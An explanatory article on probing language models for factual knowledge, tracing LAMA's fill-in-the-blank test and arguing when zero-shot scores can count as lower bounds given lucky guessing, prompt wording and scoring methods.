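# Zero-shot scores as lower bounds on what language models know

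## How did researchers first test what a language model knows?

A zero-shot score is a language model's accuracy on a task for which it has had no special training and sees no worked examples. Since 2019, researchers have used such scores to estimate how many facts a model has picked up from its training text. This is difficult because the tester sees only the answers, and a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. The best-known early attempt is LAMA, short for "language model analysis", a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from Facebook AI Research and University College London. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) described LAMA scores as a lower bound on what the models know, and much of the later work starts from that test.

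### What a language model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The units are actually tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

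A language model's only training task is predicting words, but it learns facts about the world in the process, without anyone entering them by hand. One of the textbook's examples is a sentence naming Virginia Woolf as the author of "A Room of One's Own". A model will predict the end of that sentence better if its parameters somehow store that fact.

A program writes text by picking a word from the model's distribution over next words, adding it to the end of the passage and running the model again. GPT, Claude and Llama all generate text this way, from left to right. A program can answer questions the same way. After a question about who wrote "The Origin of Species", the most likely next word should be "Charles", and after "Charles", it should be "Darwin".

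BERT, the Google model at the centre of the LAMA experiments, fills in blanks rather than continuing text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15 percent of the tokens in each training passage at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Language teachers use the same exercise, which they call a cloze test. To predict the third word of a sentence, a model that continues text can use only the first two words, whereas BERT can also use the words that follow. The drawback is that BERT is less fluent, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that people do not use models of this kind to generate text.

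A blank-filling model returns one ranked list of words for one gap, which is trivial to mark, whereas a text-continuing model can produce output of any length. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, a later test of factual knowledge, note that it is easy to check whether the right answer appears in such output but much harder to decide which other parts count as wrong answers.

The term "zero-shot" was already in use when LAMA appeared. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI tested it on reading and word prediction without training it on any data specific to those tests, and called this the zero-shot setting.

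A year later, the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), set out the distinctions that the field still uses. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, typically with thousands of labelled examples or more. Few-shot testing leaves the parameters alone and puts some solved examples, usually 10 to 100, into the prompt (the text that the model receives). One-shot testing uses a single example, and zero-shot testing uses only an instruction in ordinary language.

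Brown and colleagues also warned that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard". For example, a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may reasonably wonder what the table should contain. GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, showed this effect. With the same parameters, the model answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly when given no examples, 68.0 percent when given one, and 71.2 percent when given as many as would fit in its context window.

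LAMA's questions are barer than even this definition requires. They contain no instruction at all, just a sentence with a gap in it.

### From a fact to a score

Petroni and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts in a fixed format. Building a knowledge base from text takes a chain of programs that find names, decide which person or place each name refers to, and extract the relations between them. These programs often need labelled training data, and mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. A language model that learns from raw text avoids all of this, if researchers can retrieve the facts it has learned.

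Each fact in the test is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote one template by hand, a sentence with slots for the subject and object. The template for born-in is "[X] was born in [Y]." Filling in only the subject produces a cloze query, "Dante was born in ____." The model assigns each candidate token a probability of filling the blank, and the researchers rank the candidates by probability. If "Florence" ranks first, the model's answer for that fact counts as correct.

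The paper also uses this procedure to define knowledge, so a model "knows" a fact if it can predict the hidden object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that this is a weak standard and that BERT might simply have learned which names tend to occur together.

The measure is precision at one, or P@1. For a relation $r$ with $n_r$ facts,

$$\text{P@1}(r) = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}(o_i) = 1]$$

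where $o_i$ is the correct object of fact $i$, and the term inside the sum equals 1 if that object heads the list and 0 if it stands anywhere else. The score for a whole source is the plain average over its relations, so a relation with a hundred facts weighs as much as one with a thousand. P@10 is the looser version, which gives credit for any place in the top ten.

A model's score depends partly on the size of its vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary has more wrong words that could rank above the right one. Among the models in the study, BERT had a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and one called ELMo had about 800,000. Petroni and colleagues therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

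They also kept only facts whose answer is a single token. Longer answers require a search procedure, and its settings, such as how many candidate phrases to keep and how to treat length, would have affected the scores. Kalo and Fichtel pointed out that tokens shared by several vocabularies are frequent words, so LAMA's geographical answers are mostly countries and famous cities rather than obscure villages. This makes LAMA a fairly easy selection of facts. KAMEL also allows longer answers and covers 234 relations. Text-continuing models that reached 52.9 percent on LAMA scored 17.6 percent on KAMEL, by a measure that combines the share of their answers that are right with the share of right answers that they give. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the one-token rule, because the tests differ in other ways too, including how many answers a question can have.

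Some questions have more than one true answer, so before ranking the model's answers, Petroni and colleagues removed any other correct objects that their data listed for the same subject and relation. A true answer missing from the data still counted as a mistake.

The facts came from four sources.

| Source | Content | Relations | Facts | BERT-large, P@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth, places of death | 3 | 5,527 | 10.5 |
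| T-REx | General facts from Wikidata | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | Common-sense statements | 16 | 11,458 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | Reading-comprehension questions | – | 305 | 17.4 |

Google-RE contains about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. The researchers dropped two of its five relations because the answers were mostly several tokens long. T-REx links facts from Wikidata, a public database, to Wikipedia sentences that state them, and LAMA uses at most 1,000 facts for each T-REx relation. For each ConceptNet fact, the researchers found a sentence that contained both concepts and hid the second, as in "Ravens can ____," so they didn't need to write templates by hand. For SQuAD, they picked questions that make sense without the accompanying passage and rewrote them as statements, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity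 was developed by ____."

### What BERT-large scored

Petroni and colleagues tested six models and presented the results in Hong Kong in November 2019. The models were two sizes of BERT, two versions of ELMo (which combines a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one), and two models that continue text, fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL. They left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released the large version. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, had the highest overall score on every source. On T-REx it scored 32.3 percent, compared with 31.1 for the smaller BERT and 18.3 for Transformer-XL.

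Transformer-XL learned from 103 million words and BERT from 3.3 billion, so that last gap does not show that text-continuing models know less in general. The test format also favours BERT. In "Patrick Oboya plays in ____ position", the word after the blank strongly suggests that the answer is a role on a sports team, but a left-to-right model has to predict the answer before reading that word.

Although BERT-large got two thirds of the questions wrong, Petroni and colleagues drew a favourable conclusion about it as a knowledge base by comparing it with an ordinary fact-extraction program. They gave that program the sentences that stated the facts, plus help with matching names so generous that it could earn credit after extracting the wrong subject. The program scored 7.6 percent on Google-RE and 33.8 percent on T-REx. With no training for the task, BERT-large beat it on Google-RE and nearly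 matched it on T-REx, where always giving each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0 percent. BERT-large did less well on the SQuAD questions, scoring 17.4 percent against 37.5 percent for DrQA, a system that looks up Wikipedia articles and extracts answers from them. The gap shrank to 57.1 against 63.5 percent when a correct answer anywhere in the top ten counted.

Accuracy varied widely between relations. BERT-large scored 74.5 percent on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, though only two of the 41 T-REx relations are one-to-one. It scored 34.2 percent on many-to-one relations, where many subjects share an object, and 24.3 percent on many-to-many relations. The scoring method may explain some of that weakness, since the data is more likely to omit a correct answer when a relation has many. Within Google-RE, the model got 16.1 percent of birthplaces and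 1.4 percent of birth dates right.

Individual answers are more revealing than any of these figures. The paper prints a random sample with the model's five likeliest words for each blank, among them these:

| Query | Expected answer | BERT-large's top five, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Adolphe Adam died in ____. | Paris | Paris, London, Vienna, Berlin, Brussels |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____. | Florence | Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan, Bologna |
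| English bulldog is a subclass of ____. | dog | dogs, breeds, dog, cattle, sheep |
| Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ____. | Uganda | India, Uganda, Tanzania, China, Pakistan |
| Dani Alves plays with ____. | Barcelona | Santos, Porto, Sporting, Brazil, Portugal |

Only the query about Adam earns a point under P@1, and the other four score zero. For Conti, the model gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place, −1.8, or about one chance in six each, but ranked Rome slightly higher. For the bulldog, it put nearly three quarters of its probability on "dogs", but the answer key has the singular. For Kenya, it answered India, and the two countries do have diplomatic relations. The answer about Alves looks like a real gap in knowledge, though the model's first three guesses are all football clubs.

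BERT-large often ranked the correct object highly. Across T-REx, the correct object was among the model's ten most likely words about 60 percent of the time and among its hundred most likely about 80 percent.

These models are tiny by present standards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 500 times as many as BERT-large, and some of the open-weight models examined in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) have more than a trillion. Researchers kept using LAMA's method after larger models replaced the ones it was first used on. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this kind of testing, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets that researchers had proposed or used for it, and named LAMA as the most prominent of those for general knowledge.

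Measuring what a model knows is still difficult. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts, with ten questions per fact. Some questions check whether a model has stored the fact, and others check whether the model can produce it. By that test, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but fail to recall 25 to 33 percent when they answer without reasoning first.

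## Why was the score called a lower bound, and what must hold for it to be one?

A lower bound is a value that the true quantity cannot fall below. Petroni and colleagues called the score a lower bound in a short paragraph defending their decision to write LAMA's templates by hand. They expected the choice of template to affect the results, and for some relations they found other wordings that worked better or worse with a given model. They argued that they were therefore "measuring a lower bound for what language models know".

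The score was called a lower bound because a model may know a fact that the template fails to bring out. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with BERT. For "DirectX is developed by ____", the model ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. For "DirectX is created by ____", it ranked Microsoft first. Microsoft's probability was about 11 percent under both wordings, and it moved into first place only because Intel's fell from about 35 percent to 10.

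Other researchers soon repeated the claim. Jiang and colleagues wrote that any given prompt gives only a lower-bound estimate, and raised BERT's score by searching for better prompts. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) also treats LAMA scores as lower bounds, because there is usually more than one way to express a relation. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), repeated the claim six years after LAMA appeared. The usual justification covers only the wording of prompts, which is half of what the claim needs.

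### The comparison with a knowledge base

Petroni and colleagues supported their argument by comparing BERT to a conventional knowledge base, which files each relation under one identifier that users must supply exactly. If the database files employment under "works-For" and someone asks for "is-working-for", the measured accuracy is 0, however many employers the database lists. Similarly, BERT may score low because a template is badly worded, even if it has the facts.

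A database, though, has a correct key that the tester can look up. Jiang and colleagues use the example of Wikidata, where the code for place of birth is P19. A query that combines P19 with the code for Barack Obama returns whatever birthplace the database holds for him, so a tester who uses the right codes gets an exact measure of the contents instead of a lower bound. A language model has no such key. Petroni and colleagues made this point when explaining why they never hid the relation and asked the model to supply it. They noted that people can word a relation in many ways, so it is unclear which wording should count as the standard. Without a standard, nobody can tell how far a given template falls short of the best possible one.

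A database also returns nothing when given the wrong key, while a language model always ranks some word first. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a basic difference between the two, because users can list what a database contains but a language model assigns a probability to everything. In the paper's examples, GPT-3 completed "the first woman on the moon was" with Sally Ride, Eileen Collins and others, though no woman has landed on the moon. For "Alan Turing married", its top answer was "Sara Lavington", with a probability of 21 percent. Wikidata explicitly records that Turing had no spouse.

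A bad query can only lower a database's score, but a bad template can either lower or raise a language model's score. It can raise the score if the words it favours often happen to be right, in which case the score may not be a lower bound on what the model knows.

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested the analogy between language models and knowledge bases. In a good knowledge base, every query about a fact draws on the same entry. If a language model worked this way, then once it could handle multiple choice and answer an open question about France's capital, it should also get the multiple-choice version right. The researchers followed 230 facts in six question formats through 105 saved stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test the prediction, the model had not picked up the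 fact in the new format by the expected stage. For a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3 percent.

The researchers also searched several models for small sets of components that recall of a fact depends on in only one format. In a 7-billion-parameter model tested on countries' official languages, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts, changed by at most 8 percent.

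These results are good evidence that failing a question in one format does not prove that a model doesn't know the answer. They also make it harder to treat "what the model knows" as a single number for which every test gives a lower bound, since a model may be able to use a fact to answer one kind of question but not another.

### The evidence on wording in the LAMA paper

Petroni and colleagues presented very little evidence about templates. They gave no table of alternative wordings and no figures for how much the scores changed with the wording.

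They ran one experiment on wording, using sentences from Wikipedia instead of templates. They took up to 100 random facts for each T-REx relation and ten random Wikipedia sentences matched to each fact in T-REx, leaving out facts with fewer than ten. They hid the object in each sentence, had every model fill the gap, and recorded how highly it ranked the right answer. The rankings varied least from sentence to sentence for the two BERT models and the version of ELMo trained partly on Wikipedia, which on average ranked the right answer close to the top. Rankings from the two text-continuing models varied more.

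BERT's steadiness may partly result from memorizing particular sentences. Petroni and colleagues noted that BERT and the Wikipedia-trained ELMo were trained on more of Wikipedia than the text-continuing models, so their training data was more likely to include the test sentences. Memorization probably doesn't fully explain BERT's steadiness, because the original ELMo was not trained on Wikipedia and still came surprisingly close to BERT.

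It is hard to draw a conclusion about templates from this experiment. A Wikipedia sentence usually contains more than a subject and a relation, and the extra words may give the answer away. The experiment also covers only facts that Wikipedia states at least ten times. Finally, a distribution of ranks does not show how many facts a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another, so a reader cannot use it to judge how much a single template misses. If BERT were insensitive to wording, one template would miss little and its score would be close to the true figure. The gains that Jiang and colleagues reported suggest that BERT is sensitive to wording. Petroni and colleagues left the question open, and wrote in their conclusion that they hoped to measure the effect of varying the templates.

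### What right and wrong answers prove

Calling the score a lower bound assumes that a model may know a fact even when it answers wrongly, which everything said so far about templates supports. It also assumes that a model knows the fact whenever it answers correctly.

The bound depends only on the assumption that right answers reflect facts the model has stored. If every wrong answer also proved ignorance, the score would equal the true figure and would still be a lower bound. But if the model answers some questions correctly without having stored the facts, the score can exceed the true figure, and evidence about bad templates would not restore the bound.

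Petroni and colleagues warned, in their caveat about names that occur together, that BERT-large might not be succeeding "for the right reasons". They did not establish that right answers prove knowledge.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether such scores can be read as lower bounds. Researchers had been assuming, without saying so, that nobody can predict a fact from other facts of the same relation. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. They found that this assumption fails for many of LAMA's facts. They also noted that their analysis could not show whether a model had reached a particular right answer by storing the fact, favouring a common answer or picking up a cue in the subject's name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*,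 give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", perhaps only because the name sounds Swedish. They add that most language models cannot, by default, decline to answer, so some of their right answers will be luck.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what someone is able to do) from performance (what they do on a particular occasion). *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that passing or failing a single test does not prove that a language model has or lacks a capacity. Reading a score as a lower bound accounts for models that fail despite knowing the material, like the anxious student, but not for models that pass without knowing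 it, like the student who cheats.

Petroni and colleagues could reply by pointing to their own definition of knowing, which requires only a correctly filled blank. A right answer then proves knowledge automatically. Let $S_t$ be the set of facts that a model gets right with template $t$. For any template,

$$S_t \subseteq \bigcup_{t'} S_{t'}$$

where the right-hand side contains every fact that the model gets right with at least one template. No single template can score higher than that combined set, so the bound holds. Jiang and colleagues used a measure of this kind, which counts a fact as correct if any one of their prompts produces it, and treated it as a ceiling on what those prompts could achieve.

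The combined set may have little to do with knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about anyone could answer "Paris" to every birthplace question in one wording, "London" in another, and "Florence" in a third. With enough wordings, the combined set would include everyone's correct birthplace.

The definition also fits badly with the warning about right reasons. If filling the blank is all there is to knowing, the reasons do not matter. The warning makes sense only if knowing a fact means having stored that particular fact, and on this meaning the lower bound needs an argument that the paper does not supply. (Other researchers have proposed stricter definitions of knowing.)

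### How guessing changes the score

A little algebra shows when guessing breaks the bound. Let $K$ be the share of the tested facts that the model has stored, and $R$ the share that it retrieves from memory with a given template. Since a model can't retrieve what it has not stored, $R$ is never larger than $K$. For the remaining facts the model guesses, and a share $g$ of the guesses are right. The score, $A$, is then

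$$A = R + (1 - R)g$$

and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{A - g}{1 - g}$$

Suppose a model has stored 30 of the 100 facts on a test, and the template retrieves 20 of them. The model guesses on the other 80 and gets a quarter right, which adds 20 correct answers. It scores 40 percent, which is ten points too high to be a lower bound on the 30 percent it has stored, even though the template missed a third of the stored facts. The formula gives (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, which is the share the template retrieved and a true lower bound on the share stored.

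More generally, the score stays at or below $K$ only if

$$(1 - R)g \le K - R$$

For the score to be a lower bound, the lucky guesses must not outnumber the stored facts that the template missed. The template in the example missed ten stored facts, so the bound holds if at most ten of the 80 guesses, or one in eight, are right. Even then, a right answer does not show that the model had stored that particular fact. With ten lucky guesses, the score would be exactly 30 percent, the same as the share stored, but some of the right answers would probably be about facts the model had never stored.

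Examiners have corrected for guessing in this way for about a century. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) lists 21 methods of marking multiple-choice questions that have one right answer. One of them, which Holzinger described in 1924, gives a point for each right answer and takes away $1/(n-1)$ of a point for each wrong one, where $n$ is the number of options. Putting $g = 1/n$ into the formula above gives the same result. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation for $A$ to simulate exams with five options per question, where a candidate who knows half the answers can expect to score 60 percent.

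With five options and blind guessing, $g$ is one in five. If BERT-large guessed blindly among LAMA's roughly 21,000 candidate words, it would almost never be right, and the correction would hardly matter. But Petroni and colleagues observed that its wrong answers are generally of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, and for some relations one answer is correct for more than half of the facts. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), which applies the same correction to other tasks, sets the guessing rate at the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a model that ignores its input scores at most zero.

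LAMA's majority baseline, the score for always giving each relation's most common answer, can serve the same purpose. The table shows the formula with this baseline for BERT-large on T-REx.

| Type of relation | Score, $A$ (%) | Majority baseline, used as $g$ (%) | Implied retrieved share, $R$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 74.5 | 1.8 | 74.0 |
| Many-to-one | 34.2 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| Many-to-many | 24.3 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
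| All 41 relations | 32.3 | 22.0 | 13.2 |

The correction barely changes the score for one-to-one relations and removes most of the score for the others. These figures are rough illustrations, not estimates of what BERT-large has stored. They average over relations with very different baselines, whereas a proper correction would treat each relation separately. The right value of $g$ is also uncertain. BERT-large may guess less well than the baseline, because it has no access to the answer frequencies in LAMA, or better, because it may use cues in people's names. Since $R$ falls as $g$ rises, a tester who wants a safe lower bound should err towards overestimating $g$.

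The formula is also limited because it assumes a model either retrieves a fact or guesses, with nothing in between. Pink and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out partial knowledge and informed guessing, and Kanzow and colleagues think that most exam candidates have some partial knowledge and make some informed guesses. BERT-large's near miss on Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace looks similar, since its top five answers were all Italian cities. The model may have stored the fact that Conti was Italian, or it may have guessed Italian cities from his name alone. If it had ranked Florence slightly above Rome, LAMA would have credited it with knowing where Conti was born.

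## How much does the wording of the prompt change the score?

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation and left the effect of other wordings for later work. Jiang and colleagues measured that effect the same year, on the same T-REx facts and two BERT models. To tighten the lower bound, they searched for better prompts, which raised the score of BERT-base, the smaller model, from 31.1 percent to 39.6. In later tests of chat models, rewording usually changes the average score by less than that, but the answers to individual questions change much more than the average does.

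### Finding better templates

Jiang and colleagues took some of their templates from real text. For each relation, they listed known pairs, such as Barack Obama and Hawaii, and searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both names, assuming such sentences usually state the relation. The words between the names became a template, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gave "x was born in y". This doesn't work for "The capital of France is Paris", where the key word comes before both names. For sentences like that, they used a parser, a program that maps the grammatical links between words, to find the shortest chain of links between the names. They kept the phrase that covered this chain, "capital of x is y". This kind of mining is noisy because many sentences mention a person and a place without saying anything useful about how they are related.

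The researchers also reworded existing templates by machine translation. A translation system turned each template into seven German versions and each German version into seven English ones, and the researchers ranked the results by the probability the system assigned to the round trip. For example, "x shares a border with y" might become "x adjoins y". They kept 40 prompts per relation from either method.

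To choose among the prompts without looking at the test, the researchers collected a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation. The simplest procedure was to use whichever prompt scored best on these training facts. They also tried combining prompts, by giving each candidate answer $y$ for a subject $x$ the score

$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P(y \mid x, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is a prompt and $w_i$ its weight. In the rank-based version, the best few prompts share the weight equally and the rest get none. In the other version, the weights are learned, separately for each relation, so as to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an answer that one heavily weighted prompt makes very unlikely falls down the list.

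The table gives the best result for each approach on T-REx.

| Method | BERT-base (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Hand-written template | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single prompt | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Equal weights, top three or five prompts | 36.6 | 40.6 |
| Learned weights | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Any prompt in the pool succeeds ("oracle") | 52.6 | 56.1 |

With the hand-written templates, BERT-large scored barely higher than BERT-base. With the best single prompts, it scored five points higher, so a poor template can also hide a difference between two models. The learned weights also worked when applied to a different model. BERT-base scored 40.1 percent with weights learned on BERT-large, slightly more than with its own.

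The gains are smaller on a stricter measure. Some relations have very lopsided answers (more than half of the native-language questions have the answer "French"), so Jiang and colleagues also worked out the accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged those figures. Always giving the most common answer then scores only 2.2 percent. On this measure, BERT-base scored 22.8 percent with the hand-written templates and 22.8 percent with the best single prompts. Learned weights raised it to 26.6. The three-point gain from choosing a better single prompt therefore seems to have come mostly from common answers. That is unsurprising, because the researchers chose prompts by their ordinary accuracy, which rewards getting common answers right. (Later researchers searched for prompts using the model's own gradients, which makes it harder still to say what the search itself contributes.)

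### Small edits with large effects

The largest single improvement was for religion, where "x who converted to y" scored 60.0 points higher than the hand-written "x is affiliated with the y religion". Replacing "x is a subclass of y" with "x is a type of y" gained 22.7 points. For athletes' positions, changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" gained 23.2 points. Even a change of tense, from "x was created in y" to "x is created in y", gained 10.0 points.

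Jiang and colleagues noticed that the biggest gains came where the hand-written template was grammatically complicated or used less common wording, which suggests a link to the training text. But the religion example may only reflect a difference in word form. "The ____ religion" calls for an adjective, such as "Islamic", while "converted to ____" calls for a noun, such as "Islam". A model can therefore predict the right religion in the wrong form and score zero, as BERT-large did with "dogs" for "dog". Word form can't explain the DirectX example, where the new wording changed the answer to a different company.

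Some of the prompts also give away part of the answer. When the researchers learned weights for the religion prompts, "y tirthankara x" received 19 percent of the total weight. A tirthankara is a revered teacher in Jainism, so the prompt points towards that religion whoever the subject is.

### Why the oracle score does not measure knowledge

It is tempting to conclude from the oracle score that BERT-base knew 52.6 percent of the facts and that ordinary prompts failed to bring many of them out. But forty prompts give a model forty chances to guess. If each prompt has a probability $p$ of producing the right answer by luck, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

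$$1 - (1-p)^{40}$$

When $p$ is 2 percent, this comes to 55 percent. Real prompts for the same relation tend to produce similar answers, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody knows by how much. The oracle also couldn't be used to answer questions, because identifying the successful prompt requires already knowing the answer.

The oracle score is a poor measure of prompt quality, as one of Jiang and colleagues' abandoned experiments shows. They tried to refine their prompts by replacing one word at a time with the word to which BERT assigned the highest probability, given the training facts. This lowered the score of the best single prompt from 31.9 to 30.2 percent and that of the learned combination from 38.1 to 37.5, but raised the oracle score from 47.9 to 50.8. Similarly, the best single prompt mined from Wikipedia scored lower than the best paraphrase of a hand-written template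 (31.4 against 34.1 percent), yet the mined pool had the higher oracle score.

An oracle score rises when prompts produce different answers, whether because they retrieve different stored facts or because they lead to different guesses. The 39.6 percent from learned weights is better evidence because the combined prompts give only one answer per fact. Like any LAMA score, it still includes lucky guesses.

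### Models trained to follow instructions

BERT can't follow instructions. Developers of later models added a stage of training on many tasks phrased as instructions, often with several wordings of each task, but the first large tests showed little evidence that this made wording matter less.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measures how scores change when only the formatting of a prompt changes, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median gap between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the largest 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction training. These prompts contained solved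 examples, so the results are not zero-shot scores, and few of the tasks resemble recalling a fact.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions, which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote and the researchers checked by hand. Flan-T5-XL, an instruction-trained Google model, succeeded 19 percent of the time with "Write a word that excludes the letter" and 81 percent of the time when "lacks" replaced "excludes". The same edit cut a smaller model of the same family from 54 percent to 12, so which word works better depends on the model. On a task asking which of two words is longer, putting quotation marks around the words raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 4 percent to 70.

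### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

A prompt's wording can lower a score because the model gives a worse answer, or because it gives an equally good answer in a form the scoring program doesn't recognize. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from these scoring failures.

They ran seven models on six tests with 12 templates each, and marked the answers in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options, or extracted its answer with fixed rules. The alternative used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under conventional marking, depending on the template. The standard deviation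 across templates was 28 points under conventional marking and half a point with Gemini as the marker. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier with Gemini, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Carefully written rules can work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers' program recognized equivalent algebraic expressions, and its results were about as stable as Gemini's.

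This casts doubt on some of the earlier numbers. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by the probabilities they gave to the valid options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. Hua and colleagues did not rerun those experiments, though, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap would remain with better marking.

Some variation remains even with good marking. The researchers also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions overall, but for only 52 percent of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

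Agreement was highest, at 88 percent, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions and the closest of the six tests to LAMA. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored about 15 percent on SimpleQA. If it did about as well here, most of the agreement was on questions that it always got wrong. Agreement was missing on six of the 50 questions, and a model with 15 percent accuracy gets only seven or eight right. When a model gets few answers right, a large share of them may therefore depend on the template.

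### Steady averages and unstable answers

Whereas Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and the answer format, Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself. They generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini, used two automatic checks to discard any that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They also turned off random sampling so that answers would not vary by chance.

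Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 percent on SimpleQA with the original wording and 37.4 percent on average across wordings. GPT-4o fell from 19.8 to 17.4. Behind these small changes, a lot of individual verdicts moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. For 13.9 percent of the questions, GPT-4.1's verdict on the original wording differed from its most common verdict across all wordings, and 29.7 percent of the questions had at least two different verdicts. (The possible verdicts were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.)

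Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one wording, which sometimes added about 30 points to the ordinary score. They treat the result as an approximate upper limit on what the model knows, but it has the same weakness as Jiang and colleagues' oracle, since every extra wording is another chance to guess. Blind guesses rarely succeed on open questions like SimpleQA's, but a model that has narrowed an answer down to two or three years could easily guess the right one in at least one wording.

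Another of their experiments helps to separate guessing from recall. They had each model write its own paraphrases of a question and then answer it. GPT-3.5's score on part of SimpleQA rose from 9.2 percent to 12.3, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 percent to 68.2 because it declined far fewer questions. On balance, only about one in ten of the extra attempts was right, so the improvement looks more like extra guessing than better recall. GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39.4 percent to 41.8 while its wrong answers barely changed, as we would expect if its recall had improved. GPT-4o declined more questions than before, and its score fell.

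A single better template would probably not fix this instability, because different questions often need different wordings, as Sadrieh (2026) found in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. In tests of four models, the fit between a particular wording and a particular question accounted for 54 percent of the variation in results on individual questions, and one template was rarely best or worst throughout. This may be why Jiang and colleagues gained more from combining prompts than from picking the best one.

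*PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest recent evidence that wording still matters for factual tests. Like LAMA, its test uses Wikidata facts, but as multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran it on 18 open-weight models with reasoning modes turned off, and changed only the instructions around the questions and options. A request to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 26.5 points and raised that of IBM's granite-3.3-8b by 14.8. These are the most extreme results from more than a hundred combinations of model and wording, so they don't show the typical effect.

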